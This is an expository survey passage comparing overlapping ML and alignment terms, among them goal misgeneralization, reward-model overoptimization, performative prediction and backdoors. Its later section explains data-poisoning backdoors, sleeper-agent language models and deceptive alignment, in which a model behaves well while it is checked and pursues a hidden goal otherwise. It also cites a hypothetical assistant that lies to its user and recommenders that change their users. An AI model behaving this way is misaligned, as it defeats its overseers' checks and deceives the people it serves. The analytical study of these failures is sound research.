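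### The coin at the end of the level

In the study by Langosco and colleagues, the agent that ignored its coin was playing CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles. The player scores only by getting the coin, which is worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran on to the end of the level.

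The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But in the training levels, reaching the coin always meant reaching the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often, and raising that percentage helped further.

Their definition has two conditions. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and if the paths it takes there look like those of something with a goal. For the second condition they borrow a comparison between "agents" and "devices" from Orseau and colleagues (2018). Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, a record of what the system did. Then

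$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The agent mixture $p_{\text{agt}}$ averages, over possible goals $R$, the probability that a system pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$, weighting each goal by its prior plausibility $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. The device mixture $p_{\text{dev}}$ does the same for fixed rules $d$ that turn observations into actions without pursuing a goal. The condition is that $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. If a system takes a short route to the same corner from wherever it starts, a single goal makes all those routes likely, whereas few fixed rules would produce them.

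Langosco and colleagues tested the formula on a small grid. For paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. Lower values mean higher probability, so the formula classified these paths as goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the figures were 72 and 69, which favoured the device mixture. However, the researchers had scripted both sets of paths to imitate the two kinds of failure. In CoinRun they inferred the goal from the trained agent's behaviour, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The definition's other condition is also imprecise because it sets no threshold for "low" reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

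Even in CoinRun it is hard to say which wrong goal the agent had. The system had two trained parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, with no discernible difference between the two cases. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the actor went through the wall every time it got there ($n = 114$). Apparently the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value getting to the wall.

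*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that does not depend on rewards or reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is still capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. The model need not represent that goal internally or want anything. Langosco and colleagues do not require the model to be capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues added this requirement to exclude systems that could no longer do what their designers wanted.

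In one case, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of asking a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluating an expression. When the expression was 6 + 2, with no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. Every example had fit both the rule of asking for any unknown values before computing and the rule of always asking at least one question.

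### How much depends on the seed?

Both alignment papers connect goal misgeneralization to underspecification. Langosco and colleagues write that the relation between situation and reward is underspecified in CoinRun and in their mazes. Shah and colleagues describe misgeneralization in general as what can happen when two settings of a model's parameters both do well in training but differ in testing. Both settings would belong to what D'Amour and colleagues call the near-optimal set.

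The experimental results differ, though. D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by the variation between copies, whereas Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds. If fifty copies all ran past the coin, they would show no variation, and that test would detect no underspecification. The fault is not structural either, since an agent that sought the coin would have earned just as much in training. The likely explanation is the training procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. If that bias is strong, every run reaches the same solution.

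Whether such a procedure is underspecified depends on what "could return another model" means. If the other model only needs an equally good training score, a coin-seeking agent belongs in the near-optimal set and CoinRun is underspecified. Langosco and colleagues use the word this way. If training must produce the coin-seeking agent in practice, CoinRun may not be underspecified. The difference matters to anyone who looks for faults by retraining a model and comparing the copies, because this exposes the problem with pixelated pictures but would miss the one in CoinRun.

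One maze experiment has since supplied the missing variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time ($n = 102$, excluding cases where the line blocked the way), so it seemed to have generalised by colour rather than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the test was flawed because the agent sees a shrunken version of the picture, and shrinking made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time.

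Over 1,000 agents were trained in simplified mazes with redrawn objects, and only the random seed differed between the runs of each experiment. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained competent. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while one that moved at random took 96.

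The explanation is that the agent receives a picture as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line through either grid. One that relied on green will later favour a green line, and an observer may take this for an interest in shape. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Something else evidently affected the agents' preferences too. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

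Ramanauskas and Şimşek use both terms for this result and cite D'Amour and colleagues. The result is the clearest case of underspecification producing goal misgeneralization, but some of the variation may come from the training data. Their seed determined the training mazes as well as the starting weights, whereas D'Amour and colleagues hold the training data fixed.

### When the training data already disagree

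Dorn, Alex and Krueger write in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that goal misgeneralization "often stems from underspecification". "Often" is about right, because either failure can occur without the other.

Underspecification without goal misgeneralization is easy to find. The epidemic model, for example, has two parameters and no goal to misgeneralize. One copy of ResNet-50 can label pixelated pictures less accurately than another without doing some other task well instead. A training procedure can also be underspecified even when the random seed happens to produce the model the developers wanted.

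The best evidence that goal misgeneralization can occur without underspecification comes from a maze in which a mouse had to reach some cheese. At first the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the trained mouse went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear during training. In some training mazes, going to the corner no longer led to the cheese, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

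Shah and colleagues report something similar in a grid game with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for touching a monster, while shields earned nothing but gave protection. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around, so shields were useful. In 200-step games, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. It had received points for apples and never for shields, so training did contain information that could separate the goal of collecting apples from that of collecting shields, but too little to affect the score much.

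Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a situation "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy optimally can lose a significant amount of true reward there, and write $\alpha$ for the share of such situations in training. With total reward scaled from 0 to 1, they prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible training reward yet pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, to the detriment of the true goal.

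If 1 per cent of the mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01, so training that gets within 0.02 of the optimum can end with that mouse.

Whether this is still underspecification depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the corner-seeking mouse is not a near-optimal model, because following the cheese scores higher, and the data are not ambiguous. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the mouse counts as near-optimal, so the procedure counts as underspecified. Some tolerance is unavoidable, since real training never reaches the exact optimum. But a wide tolerance makes "underspecified" apply to every procedure that stops before correcting a small fault.

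The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. In CoinRun, for example, making exceptions in 2 per cent of levels by placing the coin at random helped a great deal. How much an agent loses by ignoring each exception may also matter. A coin placed anywhere in the level can be far from the end, whereas cheese in an enlarged corner region is still near the corner, so heading for the corner remains a good start.

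The two causes also call for different remedies. If nothing in the training data separates the goals, more of the same data will not help, and new information is needed. If distinguishing cases are present but rare, training can concentrate on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this using regret, the gap between the best reward available in a situation and the reward the agent gets. An adversary keeps choosing the mazes with the highest regret, so the cheese appears away from the corner more often, until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

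They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true reward after any shift within the range of situations considered. In their experiments, existing methods for minimizing worst-case regret were more robust than standard training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal. The approach also needs a simulator that can generate the rare cases and a reward that is reliable in those cases.

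### Shortcuts and goals

Shortcut learning is a closer match for goal misgeneralization than underspecification is, because in both, the score drops when the data distribution shifts. Shah and colleagues count several well-known shortcuts as examples of goal misgeneralization. One classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and another was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler beside it. On their reading, the first classifier's goal was to detect snow and the second's was to detect rulers.

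| Question | Underspecification | Goal misgeneralization | Shortcut learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score stay high when the failure shows? | On held-out data, yes. On a stress test it varies between copies. | No. | No. |
| Does it need a distribution shift? | Not to exist, but usually to become visible. | Yes. | To become visible, yes. |
| Is the system still competent? | The term does not settle this. | Yes, by definition. | At detecting the unintended cue. |
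| What does the term name? | A property of a training procedure. | The behaviour of a trained model. | A decision rule in a trained model. |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call goal misgeneralization similar to shortcut learning, but say that it emphasises shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies. This distinction barely applies to classifiers, because any labelling rule can be turned into a reward function that gives 1 for each answer that agrees with the rule. A classifier that follows the rule then earns the maximum reward, so every classifier has a goal in this sense. Shah and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that their examples involve a non-trivial task, but whether "detect snow" qualifies is a matter of judgement.

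The distinction is more substantial in a maze. The policy "turn right at every junction" may lead nowhere in a new maze. The goal "reach the upper right corner" requires different turns in each maze, so an agent that achieves it can still find a route, even though its goal is a shortcut.

Structural shortcuts fit goal misgeneralization less well. Shah and colleagues say that specification gaming involves incorrect feedback, meaning that the best-scoring behaviour is undesirable. The skin classifier that used ink marks meets that description, because no rule that ignored the marks could match its score on held-out pictures, even though every label was correct. When the intended rule could have scored as well as the shortcut, as with a classifier that tells stars from moons by position, the failure is closer to goal misgeneralization. "Shortcut learning" therefore includes failures that alignment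 researchers divide between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization.

### Competence and danger

Alignment researchers single out goal misgeneralization mainly because the system remains competent. A system that breaks down causes accidents, but Langosco and colleagues argue that one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

Shah and colleagues show this on a small scale with an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When it was paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside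 down, it got stuck in one place, which would usually bring little or no penalty.

Part of this argument also applies to classifiers, since the grass rule did far worse than guessing once the backgrounds were reversed. Unlike classifiers, agents act repeatedly and can affect what happens next, including what people do about the failure. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the pandemic, that keeps booking restaurants and lies to its user about the risk of infection to get her to agree.

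That example is hypothetical, and they call a more dramatic one, about a system that hacks banks, quite implausible as a literal prediction. They also concede that many of their experiments were built to produce the failure, so the results provide little evidence of how often it happens. The competence argument is a good reason to treat the failure as serious where it occurs, but it is not evidence that the failure is common.

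A sceptic can still ask what the term "goal" adds to "feature". Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents seemed to pursue objects by colour or shape, but the colour channel they used to detect the object explained much of this behaviour. The agents may have learned only to detect an object and find a route to it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer the best test so far. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first, for 276 pairs. If an agent has something like a goal, its choices should form a consistent ranking. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

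$$\sigma(\operatorname{score}(A) - \operatorname{score}(B)),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more popular object in the remaining pairs 89.73 per cent of the time. Nothing in the training had required that consistency.

This doesn't refute the sceptic, because a weighted list of features would also produce a ranking, and Brown and Young themselves explain the rankings through features. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues observed the opposite choice. "Goal" is still the more convenient word for predicting where an agent will go in a new maze, though features better explain why it learned that goal and not another.

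Brown and Young trained most of their agents to seek one object and then, in a second stage, another. They also found that preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked, and that reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. Agents with the same final task can therefore differ because of their earlier training as well as their random seed.

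### Arguments about the words

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a forum post, criticizes the term "misgeneralization" by imagining two AIs that make people happy in training and do something terrible later. One has learned a distorted concept of happiness. The other never pursued happiness but had a mixture of other drives that happened to produce it in training. The post argues that the term fits the second case especially badly, since it suggests that the AI had the right concept and extended it wrongly. Likewise, primates that invented condoms did not misgeneralize a concept of genetic fitness, because they had no such concept.

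One commenter replied that "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, as when someone says that software did the wrong thing. A critic of that reading preferred "malgeneralization", which does not imply that there was a natural way to generalise correctly. Another commenter defended the original term by comparing the CoinRun agent with the husky classifier and calling the classifier's error "concept misgeneralization". This defence keeps the word but makes it nearly a synonym for shortcut learning.

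The most useful reply came from a commenter who quoted the formal definition from Langosco and colleagues' paper as "our definition". The commenter classed the first AI as a case of misspecification because it still does well by its training objective. They also called the definition flawed, partly because it is doubtful whether a reward function can be extended beyond the situations it was written for. In CoinRun the extension is obvious, because moving the coin doesn't change what counts as a coin. For an AI that earns reward by making people happy, somebody has to decide what the reward would have been in situations nobody considered, and whether a failure counts as a wrong goal or a wrong objective depends on that decision.

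Researchers also use "underspecification" in different ways. Shah and colleagues reserve it for feedback that is correct but fits several goals, and contrast it with misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes under-specification as a frequent cause of misspecification and treats goal misgeneralization as a separate problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues base their theory on an "underspecified Markov decision process", where the word means only that features of the environment, such as the layout of a maze, can vary between levels.

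## Which other pairs of terms overlap?

*Performative prediction* and *auto-induced distribution shift* are nearly synonymous, since both describe a model changing the data it later receives. Two other pairs overlap less. The *optimizer's curse*, the statistical tendency to overestimate whichever option looks best, accounts for only part of what alignment researchers call *overoptimization*. A model with a *backdoor*, a hidden response planted by an attacker, can behave just like a *deceptively aligned* model, but the behaviour has a different origin.

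### The best-looking of ten options

Suppose a company estimates the value of ten projects that are in fact equally good. Each estimate has a random error from a standard normal distribution, so it is as likely to be too high as too low. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. On average, the largest of the ten errors is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(e_1,\dots,e_{10})] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 10\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx \approx 1.54,$$

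where $\varphi(x)$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of an error below $x$. The chosen project therefore looks about 1.54 units better than it is, although none of the estimates was biased beforehand. With two projects the excess is about 0.56, and with a hundred it is about 2.51.

This is the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) also illustrates it with a company that chooses an investment and earns less than it predicted. In the example above, the company expects too much from the project it chooses, but it loses nothing by choosing it, because the other nine projects were no better.

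Reinforcement learning researchers call the same effect overestimation bias. In Q-learning, a standard method, a program estimates the future reward from each available action and takes the highest estimate as the value of its situation. If the estimates contain errors, that value is too high on average. The program then uses it to update its estimates for earlier situations, which become too high as well. A common remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to value it. The company could do much the same by estimating its chosen project again, since the new estimate's error would average zero.

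### What a learned reward adds

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, following a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. One of them, regressional Goodhart, occurs when a proxy and a goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone. *Embedded Agency* says this mechanism is better known as the optimizer's curse. Another, extremal Goodhart, occurs when optimization reaches cases so unusual that the correlation no longer holds.

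Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, define overoptimization as optimizing against a learned model until the true objective suffers. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller ones. One method was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

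$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with $n$ up to 60,000.

The optimizer's curse alone usually would not produce the fall. If answer quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with variance 1, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean reflects real quality.

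| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Choosing from more answers makes the chosen answer more overrated but also better. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall in their gold score must come from either errors of a different shape or another mechanism. Errors of a different shape could cause a fall if very large errors are common enough, because the top scores would then go mostly to mediocre answers with errors in their favor, and average quality would fall back after its initial rise. But if the errors are unrelated to the answers, average quality cannot fall below that of an answer picked at random, because a better answer always has a better chance of the top score. A gold score below its starting point, which the formula predicts once $d$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$,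 therefore requires errors that depend on the answers.

Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart, which they illustrate with length bias, to be the main cause of the fall, but their experiments don't isolate its effect. The results are also limited because the gold model leaves out any difference between what human judges choose and what they want.

The two parts of the problem may need different remedies. Developers can collect new comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that, for reinforcement learning, spreading the same distance $d$ over $k$ rounds of this retraining would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. Retraining would not reduce the ordinary selection effect, which they associate with $\alpha$. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same across rounds, which they did not test.

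| Question | Optimizer's curse and overestimation bias | Overoptimization of a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score stay high when the failure shows? | No. A new, independent estimate removes the excess. | Yes. The same reward model gives the same high score again. |
| Does it need a distribution shift? | No. | The extremal part does, and the optimization causes the shift. |
| Is the system still competent? | Often. The best-looking option is usually a fairly good one. | At raising its score, yes. |
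| What does the term name? | A statistical error in an estimate. | The outcome of optimizing too far. |

Overoptimization and the optimizer's curse therefore overlap only partly. Overoptimization usually includes the curse, but it can also make the results worse, which the curse does not do when the errors are ordinary. Goodhart's law covers both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward-model overoptimization a form of the law, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* had already combined the law with the optimizer's curse under the name "Goodhart's curse". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that the law may even include overfitting. A term this broad helps people notice that failures are similar, but it does not help them choose between fixes such as a second estimate and new training data.

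The word "alignment" adds to the confusion. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) says that reinforcement learning researchers often discuss overoptimization of reward models but that alignment research has somewhat overlooked it. Yet Gao and colleagues had devoted a paper to the problem two years earlier and discussed what it means for AI alignment. The complaint makes more sense if "alignment research" means work on algorithms for fitting language models to human preferences, the kind of algorithms *Elephant in the Room* tests.

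### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is about. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it considers risky. The higher rate makes them more likely to default.

Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters $\theta$ goes into use. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

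$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties a designer might want in a model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk.

They show the difference with a biased coin. The chance of heads depends on a visible feature $X$, which is either 1 or −1, and on the model's prediction. The model predicts a chance of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the actual chance is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the prediction's influence. The table uses $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = 1$.

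| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance in use | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence, $\theta = \mu$ | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable, $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal, $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Repeated retraining moves $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.24, then 0.248, and on towards the stable value. The stable model's prediction is correct, but the optimal model has a smaller squared error even though its prediction is wrong by more than six percentage points. Its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and so easier to predict.

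### Whether training rewards the change

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender that its designers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its accuracy by learning to predict better or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call a change in an algorithm's data that its own behaviour causes "auto-induced distributional shift". The shift isn't necessarily bad. A collision-warning system, for example, also changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts.

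"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" is mainly about whether training teaches a system to exploit shifts in its data that it causes itself. The paper calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden".

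In an experiment by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. However, if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the guesses only to reduce the current error, almost never guessed above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, large groups often ended up guessing above 0.5. Performance was still measured by prediction error, but a learner that had made its own task easier was more likely to survive and be copied.

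The same comparison applies to the biased coin. Retraining on incoming data leads to the stable model, whose prediction is honest. If a company instead deployed many versions and kept those with the smallest errors, it would drift towards the optimal model, which exaggerates. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, retraining hides the incentive to change the coin, while selecting among versions reveals it.

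The two papers therefore describe nearly the same situation but may judge the result differently. Perdomo and colleagues treat low performative risk as a natural objective, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) calls the optimal model typically more desirable than the stable one. Krueger and colleagues consider it cheating when a recommender lowers its error by changing its users. The mainstream literature has since moved closer to this concern. In a review also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), two of Perdomo's co-authors, distinguish learning from steering and ask how far a platform can steer people through its predictions.

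Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news recommender. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but caused larger changes in its users' interests and in the mix of users. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, so weaker ones apparently did not learn to benefit from changing their users. The simulation assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in the topic. The result is evidence that population-based training can increase these changes, but it does not show that real recommenders cause them.

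One possible remedy is context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the changes one learner makes benefit another. Context swapping greatly reduced the bad guesses in the simple experiment but did not work well in the simulated recommender.

The four questions hardly separate the two terms. Both involve a distribution shift that the model causes. Neither term specifies whether the score rises or falls. A navigation system that sends everyone down the fastest road makes its prediction false, whereas the bank's interest rate helps make the bank's prediction true. Neither term implies anything about competence, and both name a relation between a model and its data. "Hidden incentive" is the exception, because it describes what a training procedure would teach a learner, and performativity can occur without such an incentive.

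One smaller difference is that in the original framework of Perdomo and colleagues, the same model always produces the same data, but a recommender's users keep changing as they read. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe later versions in which the data can depend on what happened earlier. They also argue that performative prediction is not the same as Goodhart's law. Drivers who crowd a recommended road are not trying to manipulate anything, whereas a family that buys books because a model treats them as a sign of a promising student is gaming a measure.

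### One term in both literatures

Alignment researchers have also adopted the term "performative prediction". *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies an AI that only makes forecasts, which some researchers have proposed as a safer design than one that acts. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the forecast influences whether readers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each turn out to be accurate. Under the quadratic rule, a standard way to score forecasts, the expected score is 0.82 for 10 or 90 per cent but only 0.52 for 60 per cent. The AI therefore has no incentive to choose 10 per cent over 90, even though a run is much less likely after the lower forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the highest-scoring forecast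 is generally not accurate.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) links the two terms most directly. It lists ways performative prediction could arise and cites Krueger and colleagues for one of them, population-based training. Hudson uses "performative prediction" more narrowly than Perdomo and colleagues, whose definition includes any forecast that moves the market, whether or not anything in training favours it. Hudson's list covers how a system might come to choose its predictions for their effects, which Krueger and colleagues would call a revealed incentive.

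Papers keep adding names for the shifts that a learner causes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, warn that training a recommender for long-term results gives it a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) calls a shift "endogenous", which here means the same as "auto-induced", if it arises from the learner's own actions, and combines it with shifts from outside. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses "performative drift", and divides it into changes in who or what the model encounters and changes in how features relate to outcomes. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction between a recommender's mix of users and each user's interests. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the performativity framework to language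 models that help produce the data for their own retraining.

### Planted triggers and hidden goals

An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding manipulated examples. Suppose the attacker puts a small coloured patch on a few pictures of various animals and labels them all "horse". A classifier trained on data that includes these pictures may label ordinary pictures correctly but label any picture with the patch "horse".

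*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats such a trigger as an adversarial feature, $f_{\text{adv}}$, that is spuriously correlated with the target label, since the correlation exists only in the poisoned data. On this reading, a backdoor is a shortcut that someone planted, and methods for detecting one may help detect the other. The comparison works well for the patch, but an ordinary shortcut such as the grass rule fails whenever the background happens to change, whereas an attacker decides when to trigger a backdoor. The poisoned labels also make the classifier's response to the patch correct under the specified objective, since a classifier that ignored the patch would get those training examples wrong.

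Deceptive alignment is the hypothesis that a capable model might hide a goal its developers did not intend. The model can tell when it is being trained or tested, and it behaves well then because the developers would otherwise change it. Once it no longer expects to be changed, it pursues its own goal. Goal misgeneralization assumes less, since the agent need not know anything about its training.

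| Question | Backdoor from poisoned data | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score stay high when the failure shows? | By the attacker's labels, yes. By correct labels, no. | Not necessarily. It stays high during training and tests. |
| Does it need a distribution shift? | The trigger has to appear. | The model has to believe that its situation has changed. |
| Is the system still competent? | On ordinary inputs, yes. | Yes, since it has to plan. |
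| What does the term name? | A planted rule in a trained model. | A model's goal and its reason for behaving well. |

Backdoored models and deceptively aligned models can both pass every test and then do harm, so two papers from 2026 classify the same experiment differently. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, which they called "sleeper agents", to be helpful under most conditions but harmful in a particular context, such as when their instructions mentioned a certain year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes sleeper agents as a backdoor attack that differs from older ones because its triggers look ordinary. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers the same work under deceptive alignment, although it says that the hidden behaviour is "attacker-specified".

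"Backdoor" is the better word by these definitions, because the researchers chose the condition and the response and trained the models to connect them. The models did not need a goal of their own or any reason to hide it. The survey reports that the behaviour survived later safety training, which is good evidence that such training can miss a hidden response once it exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The survey also cites a detector that was 92.5 per cent accurate on known sleeper agents. Their behaviour was also planted, so that figure may be a poor guide to how well the detector would work on a model that developed such behaviour on its own.

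The idea of a trigger as a spurious feature also transfers poorly to deceptive alignment. In the poisoned collection, some pictures have the patch and others don't, so the patch can correlate with a label. If developers monitor a model throughout training, "nobody is checking" is never true during training, so it can't correlate with anything. The model would have to infer from its goal what to do when nobody is checking. It might also respond to many clues that nobody is checking, so a search for one fixed trigger could miss the behavior.

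A model might also learn from ordinary data, without any attacker or plan, to behave differently when a prompt mentions a certain year. Its answers could be the same as those of a poisoned model or a deceptive one, so the behaviour alone would not show which remedy to use. Removing the poisoned examples and retraining should get rid of a planted backdoor, but the other two cases would have no such examples to remove.

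## How is the origin of an idea traced, and where does a second name break the trace?

Lineage tracing, or finding where an idea came from, usually involves collecting papers about the idea and following the citations between them. A second name mainly disrupts the collecting step, because a search for one name leaves out the papers that use only the other, along with every citation those papers make or receive. Two connected groups of papers can then look independent. Citations also miss ideas that spread through forum posts, and ideas so familiar that authors no longer give a source.

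### From search terms to a main path

A tracer first chooses search terms and enters them in a database of titles, abstracts and keywords, then discards irrelevant results and looks up which of the remaining papers cite one another. A citation index makes this easier by listing the later papers that cite each earlier one. Eugene Garfield, the founder of the company ISI, was writing about such indexes as early as 1956.

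Suppose the search finds four papers: A from 2016, B from 2018, C from 2019 and D from 2021. B and C each cite A, and D cites both B and C.

| Kind of link | When two papers have it | Links in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | One paper cites the other. | B to A, C to A, D to B, D to C |
| Co-citation | A later paper cites both. | B with C, because D cites both |
| Shared references | Both papers cite the same earlier one. | B with C, because both cite A |

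Direct citation, where C cites A, is the best evidence of contact, because nobody can cite a paper they haven't heard of. C may still owe nothing to A, for instance if a reviewer asked for the reference. Co-citation, where D cites both B and C, depends on how later researchers see the two papers. D may cite them together because they seem alike, even if they were written with no knowledge of each other. Shared references, where B and C both cite A, suggest a common source, but B and C could have used A for different purposes.

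The last step is to extract the main path, the chain of citations that best connects the oldest papers to the newest. If C also cites B, an idea could have passed from A to D in three ways: A–B–D, A–C–D or A–B–C–D. Each link's score is the number of these routes that use it, so A–B and C–D score 2, and A–C, B–C and B–D score 1. The route A–B–C–D totals 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 and each shorter route totals 3, so the main path runs through all four papers. Adding up scores favours long chains, and it treats a passing mention the same as a citation of work the paper relies on heavily, so a main path is at best a list of places to look for influence.

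If B describes the same idea under another name and the search misses it, only A–C–D remains. C then appears to have developed directly from A, even if its central idea came from B. C still cites B, but a tracer who links only the papers in the collection will never use that citation.

### One hundred papers and two names

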